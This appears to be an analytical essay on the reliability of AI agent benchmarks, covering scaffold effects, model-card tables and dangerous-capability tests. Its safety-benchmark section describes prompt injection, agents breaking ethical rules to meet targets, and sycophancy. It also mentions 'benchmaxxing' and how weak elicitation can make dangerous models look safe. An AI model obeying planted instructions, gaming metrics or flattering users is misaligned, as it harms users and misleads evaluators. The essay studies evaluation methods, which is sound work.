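Harbor's eight models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were 45 percentage points apart on average. Almost any reasonable test would rank those two correctly. HAL has more models, but it counts each reasoning setting of a model separately, so its list contains near-duplicates that are hard to tell apart. A wider range of models makes M larger in the formula. Widening the gaps between HAL's models by about 40% would double M and raise the reliability of a single benchmark from 0.46 to 0.63.

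Rank correlations can also be high when a test fails to separate the best models. Shi and colleagues estimate that five of the eight models score within about 11 points of one another, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini well below them and GPT-5-nano far behind. Suppose two benchmarks agree on these three tiers but rank the models randomly within each tier. Their rank correlation would still average about 0.74, enough for one to count as redundant, even though they would agree only by chance on which leading model is best.

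Buyers usually need to rank similar models. A company is more likely to compare three or four leading models, or several cheap ones, than to choose between GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the invented example, halving the spread of the models cuts M to 0.25, and the reliability of ten benchmarks drops from 0.76 to 0.44. The errors might also shrink if similar models share the same strengths, but probably not by as much.

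Earlier research cited by Shi and colleagues found the same weakness. Short tests often failed to rank models that were close to each other in rank, and predictions from a few tasks got worse for models stronger than those used to choose the tasks. Developers face this second problem when they test a new flagship model.

Redundancy is therefore a good reason to leave out benchmarks when tracking progress across very different models. It is a weaker reason when a buyer is choosing between two models with similar overall performance, because the small differences that a general factor doesn't explain may determine which is better.

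### Where prediction failed

Shi and colleagues also hid half of each system's scores and predicted them from the other half. The typical error was 6.3 percentage points. The error was 0.4 points for HumanEvalFix, a set of small programming repairs, 16.8 for LAB-Bench, the questions about figures in biology papers, and 20.2 for FinanceAgent, a test of financial research. The largest error was 22.1 points, for ResearchCodeBench, where agents write code for machine-learning research.

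A prediction that is off by 20 points is too inaccurate to help choose a system. Always guessing a benchmark's average score gave a typical error of 11.7 points across all 54 benchmarks.

These failures may have different causes. Results on FinanceAgent's tasks are more consistent with one another than those in most benchmarks, which suggests that it measures something the other benchmarks miss. LAB-Bench is harder to interpret because some of its unexpected results may have come from which scaffolds could open the figures rather than which models understood biology.

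A bank that relied on the general factor would be relying on it where it worked worst.

### When safety rankings disagree

Breadth makes a ranking more reliable only if some models are consistently better than others across benchmarks, which may not be true of safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target.

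These are the scores of four of the models, out of 100, where higher means less safe:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for least safe on AgentDojo.

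Li and colleagues measured agreement among all four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings are identical and averages about 0.25 for four unrelated ones. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10. Random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time (p = 0.94).

Within AgentDojo, however, the rankings from four of its work settings, including banking and travel, agreed closely, with τ values between 0.76 and 0.92. Adding more AgentDojo tasks would therefore produce a stable ranking, but one that differs from the rankings on the other safety benchmarks.

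This result may be unreliable. Ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it barely ranks them. The AgentDojo scores are also strange. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for every attack on AgentDojo but resisted every attack on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues believe this is genuine, because very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. But they calculate the attack success rate by subtracting AgentDojo's security score from one, which would reverse the ranking if a higher score actually meant that more attacks succeeded. There is no direct evidence of this mistake, but it is worth checking because a rough recalculation from the published scores, with the AgentDojo column reversed, gives a W of about 0.5, which would be substantial agreement.

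A second study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), leaves the question open. It tested six models for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), mostly with questions rather than agent tasks. A combined safety score had a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88, so the true reliability could be anywhere from zero to very high. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a release decision on the combined score.

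If safety is several unrelated properties, M is close to zero, and no number of benchmarks will produce a dependable overall ranking. A developer would still need broad testing to find each weakness, but should report the results separately. If a model refuses harmful requests but obeys every planted instruction, an average would make it look moderately safe and hide the particular way in which it is dangerous.

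### A general ranking and one job

The formula counts MB, which covers each model's special strengths in one kind of work, as error. Those strengths make a general ranking less reliable, but they may be useful to a company that needs a model for a single job.

With the invented variances, M and MB are both 1, so general ability accounts for only half of the variation in models' performance on a company's particular job. Even if the company knew the true general ranking without error, that ranking would put only about 75% of pairs of models in the right order for the job. A single benchmark with 300 tasks of the right kind would order about 90% of pairs correctly, although the same benchmark scored only 0.45 as a general ranking.

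The advantage depends on the benchmark resembling the job, and a shared label such as "software" or "finance" doesn't guarantee that. In HAL, the model-by-task effect was larger than the model-by-benchmark effect (standard deviations of 0.88 and 0.52). In Harbor, the single factor explained 67% of the variation between benchmark scores but only 32% at the level of individual tasks. Averaging over a benchmark therefore hides many differences between models that would matter to someone who needs only one type of task done. Hardy and colleagues infer that developers might do best to choose a model and scaffold separately for each task. They admit this is inconvenient because it requires knowing what each task demands.

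## How much of a score belongs to the scaffold?

On CORE-Bench Hard, the test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 has three very different scores. HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives its results in two scaffolds, and the page for *Claude Code* gives the third:

| Scaffold | Tasks solved (of 45) | Pass rate | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL's generalist scaffold | 15 | 33.3% | $127 |
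| CORE-Agent | 19 | 42.2% | $169 |
| Claude Code | 35 | 77.8% | $87 |

CORE-Bench's builders wrote CORE-Agent specifically for its tasks, but Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, nearly doubled CORE-Agent's score at about half the cost. According to Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 note, the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported the better result soon after HAL published its own, and the HAL team spent three days validating it.

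In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks than the older Opus 4.1. But Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in Claude Code, the same as Opus 4.5 scored in CORE-Agent, so comparing only those two scores would suggest that Anthropic had made no progress between the models.

### What a scaffold changes

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let an agent try something, look at the result and revise it. Terminus-2, the scaffold that Shi and colleagues ran with every model, goes straight from planning to execution to completion, with no built-in step for checking and correcting. After reading failed attempts, the researchers found that this hurt Terminus-2 on tasks that needed several rounds of refinement.

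HAL's records suggest that checking helps. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed when they fixed a mistake partway through. Agents that verified their results, for example by writing a test, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These are only correlations, and mistakes may be easier to fix on easier tasks.

Scaffolds also differ in their tools. Terminus-2 offers only a command line, without built-in tools for viewing images or searching the web, so an agent has to find its own way to do both, which can use up the time limit. When Shi and colleagues matched Harbor-Index attempts task by task, 42% timed out in Terminus-2, compared with 26% in the other scaffolds.

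On the web, the scaffold determines how the agent sees a page. HAL ran Online Mind2Web with SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and with Browser-Use, which operates the browser through automation software and relies more on the text and controls in the page's code. A screenshot shows the layout, including a pop-up that covers a button, but the model has to work out where to click. A list of controls makes clicking easier but can leave out the layout. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

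Sometimes a badly worded prompt causes the difference in scores between scaffolds. AssistantBench instructs agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but one scaffold's prompt instructed them to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader marked wrong.

### Signal for a buyer, error for a researcher

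Suppose model A scores 60 in one scaffold and 50 in another, while model B scores 52 and 58. A company choosing among these four systems should take model A in the first scaffold. The ten extra points A gets there count as signal, because they are part of what the company is buying. For a researcher who wants to know which model is better, those ten points are error, because both models average 55 and the winner depends on the scaffold.

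Hardy and colleagues calculated how reliably each of HAL's nine benchmarks ranks fixed model–scaffold systems and how reliably it ranks the underlying models. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. The gap was largest on Online Mind2Web, at 0.974 for systems and 0.148 for models. New tasks of the same kind would barely change the order of the systems, but that order is a poor guide to which model would score highest with a different scaffold.

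The high figures for systems apply only while the model and scaffold stay the same. A company that updates its scaffold every few weeks runs a slightly different system after each update.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate *inter-scaffold reliability*, which is how closely two scaffolds would agree on the order of the same models, given the same tasks. In the notation of generalizability theory, with each variance now measured within one benchmark, it is

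inter-scaffold reliability = (M + MT/n) / (M + MT/n + MS + R/n)

As before, M stands for lasting differences between models, MS for a model's advantage with a particular scaffold, MT for its advantage on a particular task, R for the residual, and n for the number of tasks. MT counts as agreement here because both scaffolds are tested on the same tasks, so a model that happens to know the right library for a task benefits under both.

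Estimates of inter-scaffold reliability run from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Yet switching scaffolds nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard. Two scaffolds can rank models similarly and still give them very different scores, so high reliability doesn't make it safe to compare a score from one scaffold with a score from another.

These estimates are rough. The 95% intervals are 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. They don't overlap, so the two benchmarks probably differ, but each had only two or three scaffolds. Some of the benchmarks in between allow almost no comparison, because only two of the 24 models on SWE-bench Verified Mini and one of the 13 on USACO ran in both scaffolds. Agreement can also be low because the models are nearly equal.

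Scaffolds also affect which tasks an agent solves, perhaps more than how many. The pooled HAL data gave an estimated 84% probability that success on individual tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model. Two scaffolds with the same pass rate may therefore fail on quite different tasks, and a company that needs only some of those tasks done could have a clear reason to prefer one scaffold over the other.

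### Specialised and general scaffolds

Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models in scaffolds specialised for one benchmark and in their own generalist scaffold, which used the same general-purpose tools and prompts on every benchmark. SWE-agent, which gives the model custom commands for editing code, beat the generalist in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini. CORE-Agent, whose prompts direct the model towards reproducing research, beat it in nine of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so it may still suit someone with a tight budget and easy tasks.

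However, Claude Code, a general coding scaffold, later beat the specialised one on CORE-Bench Hard by 16 tasks. HAL's comparison therefore shows only that specialised scaffolds beat one particular generalist in 2025, not that specialisation wins in general. A well-made general scaffold may now be better than an older specialised one, especially if a newer model needs less guidance.

Costs can vary far more than accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 to run and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, about nine times as much, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The systems also use different models, so the cost difference can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. A buyer pays for the whole system, so this distinction hardly matters to them.

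### A small average effect

In the Harbor study, the scaffold seems to matter much less. Shi and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a benchmark's difficulty, a model effect and a scaffold effect. The best and worst models were 45.1 percentage points apart, 5.2 times the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds. The researchers conclude that a good scaffold can't substitute for a capable model.

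That is a fair conclusion about models as different as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the five strongest models span only 10.6 points, barely more than the scaffolds do. Adding up the study's published estimates gives these average scores across the 54 benchmarks:

| Model | In Terminus-2 | In its own company's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.9 | 65.1 |
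| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.2 | 57.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9 | 64.6 |

GPT-5.4 ranks last of the five models in Terminus-2 but third when each model runs in its own company's scaffold. It gains 8.7 points from the switch, while the Gemini models gain half a point. The differences between the bottom three in Terminus-2 could be due to chance, and the calculation assumes that all of a company's models gain equally from its scaffold. Even so, the scaffold effect, though small compared with a 45-point range, is large enough to reorder the models a buyer would be considering.

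Averages can hide a scaffold's effect on how models rank. In the earlier example, models A and B average 56 with the first scaffold and 54 with the second, but A leads B by eight points with the first and trails by eight with the second. The statistical model used for Harbor has no separate term for how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold, so its ratio of 5.2 doesn't measure this effect directly.

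The Harbor data show another sign that scaffolds matter. The general factor explained 67% of the variation in scores, and the next largest factor explained 10%. This second factor separated the eight systems in Terminus-2 from the eight in the companies' own scaffolds, with no overlap.

Other evidence puts the scaffold's share higher. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. In a separate analysis of that benchmark, Epoch AI concluded that the scaffold affects performance as much as the model's capabilities do. Hardy and colleagues' estimates for scaffolds and models on HAL are also about equal, with standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.78, but the scaffold figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.74.

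But a more elaborate scaffold doesn't always help. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, roughly the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. One of METR's default scaffolds, ReAct, has the agent take an action, look at the result and repeat. Another, Triframe, adds an adviser that the agent consults before each action. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 achieved a longer time horizon than the same model in METR's default scaffolds.

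These results are broadly compatible, because replacing a poor scaffold with a good one can change a score greatly, as on CORE-Bench Hard, while replacing one good scaffold with another may change it little. The ratio will vary with the models and scaffolds tested, and the figure of 5.2 comes from a study with very different models and four fairly capable scaffolds.

### Tuned scaffolds and common scaffolds

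A depth-first benchmark encourages developers to build a scaffold for it, because they have only one kind of work to support and every improvement shows up in the score. The resulting score can be a good estimate of what a model can do with the right tools. That is more useful to a company that will give the model similar tools than to one that plans to run it in an ordinary coding assistant. When two developers each tune their own scaffold, the difference between their scores also reflects how much work each put in.

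The scaffold can also affect how well a benchmark separates models. Hardy and colleagues found that much of what CORE-Bench Hard adds to the reliability of HAL's overall ranking comes from runs that used the CORE-Agent scaffold. Leaving out just those runs made the pooled results much less certain.

A battery can't easily have a specialised scaffold for each of 54 benchmarks, so a common one is the practical choice. It is also fairer, because no model gets better tools than another. The risk is that the common scaffold limits every model's performance. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its SWE-bench Verified scaffold in February 2026. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch retested key models, so the earlier scores had understated what some of them could do.

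Using the same scaffold for every model also favors some models over others. By Harbor's estimates, OpenAI's models score nearly nine points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, while Google's score almost as high in Terminus-2 as in Gemini CLI. On Harbor-Index, GPT-5.5 solved 23 of the 82 tasks in Codex but 16 in Terminus-2, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17 in Claude Code but 13 in Terminus-2. GPT-5.5's lead fell from six tasks to three with the shared scaffold.

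Claude Code didn't raise every model's score. Of the six models from other companies that ran in it, three solved one or two more tasks in Terminus-2, two did equally well in both, and one solved one more in Claude Code. With one attempt per task, these differences could easily be chance. The costs differed more. A full run of GLM 5.2, an open model, cost $205 in Claude Code and $52 in Terminus-2, though Shi and colleagues warn that poor reuse of stored text may have inflated the Claude Code costs for these six models.

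It is probably better to compare models in more than one scaffold, as Hardy and colleagues recommend. This needn't require more rollouts, since running 150 tasks in two scaffolds takes as many as running 300 in one. By their average estimates for HAL, switching from the one-scaffold design to the two-scaffold design would raise the reliability of the nine-benchmark ranking from about 0.75 to 0.83, and that of a general ranking based on a single benchmark from 0.46 to 0.55. The calculation assumes that both scaffolds are typical of those people use. Adding one that nobody would deploy could make the ranking look more thorough without making it more useful. The calculation also leaves out the work of getting a second scaffold to run.

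## What can be compared in a model card?

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's scores with those of its rivals on benchmarks the company has chosen. The columns are labeled with model names, but the scores are for model–scaffold systems, and the system used under the same model name can change from one benchmark to the next.

### Three tables with little in common

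Recent examples are the tables on Anthropic's page for Claude Fable 5.2, on the launch page OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the card for one of Google's cheaper models. Launch pages print a short selection. The full card for Claude Fable 5 runs to more than 300 pages. These are the agent benchmarks that at least two of the three tables share, with their version numbers:

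| Benchmark | Work tested | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | Yes | Yes | Private set |
| FrontierCode | Code quality | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | No | 4.0 | 2.1 and 3.0 |
| DeepSWE | Long software tasks | No | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Desktop tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
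| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific research | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |

Anthropic's table also has FrontierSWE for software, WANDR for web search, the Remote Labor Index for knowledge work, a robot simulator, and tests of hacking and protein design. OpenAI adds several hacking tests and BrowseComp, another search test. Google adds a legal benchmark and GDPval-AA, which covers knowledge work.

Only AutomationBench appears in all three without a change of version. WebArena and SWE-bench appear in none of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) included SWE-bench Pro in May, but the August card for 3.7 Flash omits it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro came out between the two cards and may be the reason. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* still gives SWE-bench Pro scores for both 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

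Most rows in these batteries, such as FrontierCode for software and OSWorld for computer use, test one domain in depth. None of the three developers averages its rows, though OpenAI and Google each include as a row the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The benchmarks a company chooses for its table affect how its model ranks. GPT-6 Astra has the top score on most of the individual agent benchmarks in OpenAI's table, but it comes fourth of six models on the Intelligence Index and third of five on the coding agent index from the same publisher. OpenAI did print both index results, and a company's newest model would probably also lead on many tests that an outsider picked. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 or its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, comes first outright on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. Google's August card is less favorable to Gemini 3.7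 Flash, which loses to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and OSWorld.

### What changes between columns

Effort settings control how much a model reasons before it acts. Anthropic's table shows each model at its highest available effort unless labeled otherwise. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at "xhigh" effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium, so a reader can't tell how much of the eight-point gap comes from the setting.

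OpenAI reports the best score across effort settings. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates the score. If a model were equally good at five settings, with a standard error of three points at each, its best result would be about 3.5 points too high on average.

Prompts also differ. For FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction, similar to one in its Codex scaffold, to avoid unrelated clean-up and excess test files and to aim for code that a maintainer could merge. FrontierCode marks agents down for changes outside the task, so the instruction covers much of what the test measures. OpenAI says it didn't optimise the wording for the benchmark, and the score may well be fair for someone who plans to use Codex. But Claude Opus 5, apparently without the instruction, scored 53.4% to Astra's 53.3% on the main set, and it's unknown what Opus would have scored with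 it.

Developers often don't test their rivals' models themselves. In its June card, Anthropic took most of its rivals' scores from other developers' publications or public leaderboards. Google DeepMind (2026) did much the same for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it ran 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash itself and took the other models' scores from elsewhere. That row at least includes the name of its scaffold, Terminus-2, which many rows omit.

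A model's score on the same benchmark can differ between companies' tables. On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, GPT-6 Astra has 64.6% in OpenAI's table and 68.1% in Anthropic's. OpenAI gives Gemini 3.8 Flash 43.6% on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, the same score Google gives the older 3.7 Flash. That could be a coincidence, or someone may have copied the wrong model's score.

Google's own pages also report different scores for the same model. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 85.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 according to its model card and 81.6% according to Google Cloud. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.4% according to Tabbit's copy of Google's launch table and 90.8% according to the guide. The newer model's lead is therefore between 3.6 and 9.2 points, depending on which figures are compared.

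Cards also change after publication. By 25 June, 16 days after releasing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic had corrected the model's name on figures for three benchmarks, including FrontierCode and AutomationBench. For another test, it had withdrawn its description of a grading change that wasn't used in the published runs.

### Empty cells, and full ones that don't compare

Gemini 4 Carbon has no score on seven of the 14 benchmarks in Anthropic's table. Scores like these aren't missing at random. For example, OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refuse most of the questions. Averaging only the reported scores would ignore those refusals.

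A full row can be just as hard to use. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, Anthropic prints four scores between 61% and 76.3% and says in a footnote that each lab's scores come from different tasks. The score in GPT-6 Astra's column is for another model, GPT-6 Cyber, and the one in Fable 5.2's column is for Mythos 5.2. Readers can use the row to see progress among Anthropic's models, but not to rank them against OpenAI's.

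### The same name on a different test

Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists five versions of Terminal-Bench in 15 months. Version 3.0, in July 2026, introduced a new set of 74 tasks. Version 4.0, in August, removed eight tasks, revised 20 and added none. A single model card reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 85.8% on version 2.1 and 14.9% on version 3.0.

Even a modest revision to a benchmark can change scores. According to Terminal-Bench, version 4.0 removes saturated tasks, fixes others and adjusts the time and computing power that agents get. An agent that had solved 34 of the 74 tasks, including all eight that were removed, would fall from 46% to 39% even if its results on the remaining tasks stayed the same. The new allowances tend to raise scores, because fewer agents now run out of time.

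With 66 tasks left, each is worth about 1.5 percentage points. In Artificial Analysis's runs of version 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1%, so about two tasks separate first place from third. The scores are easier to compare because one tester ran all three models, but Carbon ran at "high" effort and Astra at "max".

A new version of an index can also reverse the ranking of two models. On version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 61.2. On version 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Astra leads by 57 to 49. Different settings may account for part of this swing of more than 12 points, but the most likely cause is that Artificial Analysis changed the mix of tests. In an outside composite, the evaluator chooses which results to include instead of the developer.

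### Scores that two models earned

Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that detect requests about hacking or biology and pass many of them to another model. In most Claude applications, flagged hacking requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's scores for Fable include these safeguards unless labeled otherwise, so the Fable column can include output from three models.

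Suppose the safeguards flag a share r of the tasks. If Fable solves a share p of the rest and the fallback model solves a share q of the flagged ones, then

score with fallback = (1 − r) × p + r × q

If the tester counts refusals as failures, the score no longer includes correct answers from a fallback model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the earlier Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of independent tests when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. Its standing dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, Fable 5 refused 9% and still finished with a record 53%. If Opus 4.8 got half of the refused questions right, it supplied 4.5 of those 53 percentage points.

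Either way of counting can be right for some buyers. Anthropic's own applications mostly switch models automatically, but API customers have to set up the fallback themselves. The lower score is more relevant to a company that hasn't done so. This hardly matters on many tasks. For example, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, against 75.3% for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash against Claude Opus 5

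In September 2026 Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, which costs less than a sixth as much as Claude Opus 5 per input token. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* puts it ahead of other frontier models on a financial benchmark and a legal one. The finance, law and Terminal-Bench figures below come from a copy of Google's table in *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, published by the software vendor Vellum. The OSWorld figures come from Tabbit's copy of the table, and the DeepSWE figures come from OpenAI.

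| Benchmark | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Finance Agent v2 | 61.4 | 58.6 | Gemini, by 2.8 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 10.0 | 6.7 | Gemini, by 3.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 73.8 | 73.7 | Gemini, by 0.1 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 59.0 | 75.4 | Opus, by 16.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19.1 | 51.8 | Opus, by 32.7 |

Opus 5 scores higher than Gemini on the mean of the five rows (53.2 to 44.7) and on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index (63.1 to 58.7), but neither average describes any of the five kinds of work very well. Someone who wants an agent to analyse company accounts might pay several times as much for Opus 5 because of its higher average, although Gemini did slightly better on the relevant row. Someone with long command-line jobs would expect the two models to be fairly close based on the averages, but Opus 5 finished about 34 of the 66 tasks and Gemini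 about 13.

The rows aren't equally reliable. A gap of 21 tasks out of 66 is far too large to be luck, and OpenAI's table has almost the same figures, 19.1% and 52.6%. DeepSWE is a tie, since Gemini leads by a tenth of a point in OpenAI's figures, while Opus 5 leads with 74.0% in Google's own table. The financial and legal leads are small, and the scores have no error bars. It is safer to conclude that Opus 5's large advantage at the command line doesn't carry over to these tasks than that Gemini is better at them.

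On the legal benchmark, both models also fail at least 90% of tasks, so Gemini's first place doesn't show that it can do a lawyer's job. The older Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 8.8% there, yet Google's card for that model reports 90.7% on "Harvey LAB-AA", which appears to be nearly the same test. The higher score may include credit for each requirement the work meets, while the lower one may include only work that meets them all. If each task had 25 independent requirements, an agent that met each one 90.7% of the time would meet all 25 about 9% of the time.

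Averages can also make very different models look nearly equal. In Google DeepMind's August card, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 56 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 55. Gemini scored higher on AutomationBench, with 30.4% to Sonnet's 10.7%, but Sonnet scored higher on Agents' Last Exam, with 33.3% to Gemini's 26.3%.

### Tests that decide a release

The tables so far help to sell a model. Cards also report tests of whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, which bear on whether and how the developer releases it. Google compares the results with *critical capability levels*, which mark abilities that call for its strictest precautions. In April 2026, it added "tracked" levels in some domains, according to an update to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google also sets alert thresholds, which a model reaches before the critical level.

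The August card covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and AI research together with misalignment. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached none of the levels, but it reached the alert thresholds for weapons and hacking.

These tests need depth in a specific domain because causing the harm takes a series of steps, and a general biology exam wouldn't show whether a model can supply the one step an attacker is missing. Google DeepMind's safety report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro begins with scenarios, drawn from published research, case studies and expert opinion, in which the model could give an attacker meaningful help. It describes estimates of the harm as highly uncertain. For 3.7 Flash, experts tried to get the model's help from start to finish in two weapons scenarios.

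Some of the experts obtained accurate and usable information across both scenarios. Google still placed the model below the critical level, because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it to get certain details. The need for steering is a reasonable argument for this placement, since a novice might not know what to ask. The modest average is less reassuring, because an attacker needs only one successful attempt.

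*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do, by giving it good tools, enough time and repeated attempts, with the safeguards off. Developers have good reason to do this well for a capability table, because poor elicitation lowers the model's score by a few points. In a danger test, however, poor elicitation makes the model look safe, which helps a company that wants to release it.

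A test's limits can change its results a great deal. OpenAI tested its models on 20 serious flaws found in Chrome's JavaScript engine between June and August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.5% of attempts when the test stopped it after 300 turns, and in 11.5% with similar settings but fewer limits. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a program's logic without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The four-attempt figure is a better guide to what a patient attacker could do.

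OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its own safety framework. It relied on benchmarks and on experts, who found that Astra without its usual safeguards could use previously unknown flaws to run code in well-defended browsers. The conclusion doesn't depend on how other companies' models perform. Astra would be just as dangerous if a rival had scored higher, and the most capable model in a weak field might be safe to release. A table ranking models by capability is therefore of little use for this decision, even when the ranking is reliable.

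OpenAI released Astra despite the threshold, with safeguards that make it refuse advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a demonstration attack. A decision like this requires measuring both what the model can do without safeguards and what users can get from it with them on. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure the first and Fable to measure the second. It treated Mythos 5 as capable of helping with known chemical or biological weapons but not with new ones, and said the judgment about new weapons was much less clear than for earlier models.

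OpenAI has also warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments developers make that a model is safe enough. A flaw that lowers scores can make a dangerous model appear safe. Suppose a developer would treat 50% on a hacking test as dangerous, and a model can solve 60% of sound tasks. If 30% of the tasks reject correct work, the model scores 42% and appears safe. Contamination inflates scores, which would at least make the developer more cautious. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the standard ExploitBench and 39.0% on a set of recent vulnerabilities, which OpenAI built because the model might have seen the older ones. Contamination may explain the gap, but the recent vulnerabilities may also be harder, and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

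Google based its release assessment of Gemini 3.8 Flash largely on the results for 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports no material increase in the dangerous abilities that its framework covers. But in its launch post, Google credits the new model's gains partly to rigorous training in cybersecurity, and the model's score on the harder part of BioMysteryBench, a biology research test, rose from 43.5% to 56.5%. Neither fact proves that the model became more dangerous, since it could be better at finding security flaws or doing ordinary biology without being better at exploiting those flaws or developing weapons. However, 3.7 Flash had already reached two alert thresholds, so even a fairly small increase could matter, and the new card gives no new figures that would let readers check for one.

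### The dispute over Gemini 4

Google unveiled its flagship model, Gemini 4, on 30 September 2026. The next day, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered complaints about the model that Bloomberg had reported. Business Standard also ran the Bloomberg story, under the title *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*. People with direct access to the project told Bloomberg that Gemini 4 did well on industry benchmarks but less well when employees used it for work, particularly on certain coding tasks. One of them named front-end design, the look and feel of apps and websites.

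Google replied that it would be inaccurate to describe Gemini 4 as underperforming in areas such as coding. An employee familiar with its development said there was "large consensus" inside the company that the model was at the frontier, and denied that it struggled with messy, real-world code. Other employees expected it to trail Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in some areas even at its best.

Two of Bloomberg's sources thought Gemini 4 suffered from "benchmaxxing", or pursuing high test scores at the expense of usefulness, according to 鲍's Chinese summary of the story, *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*. Edwin Chen, founder of the start-up Surge AI, compared such scores to a child's SAT results, which don't carry over to real-world performance.

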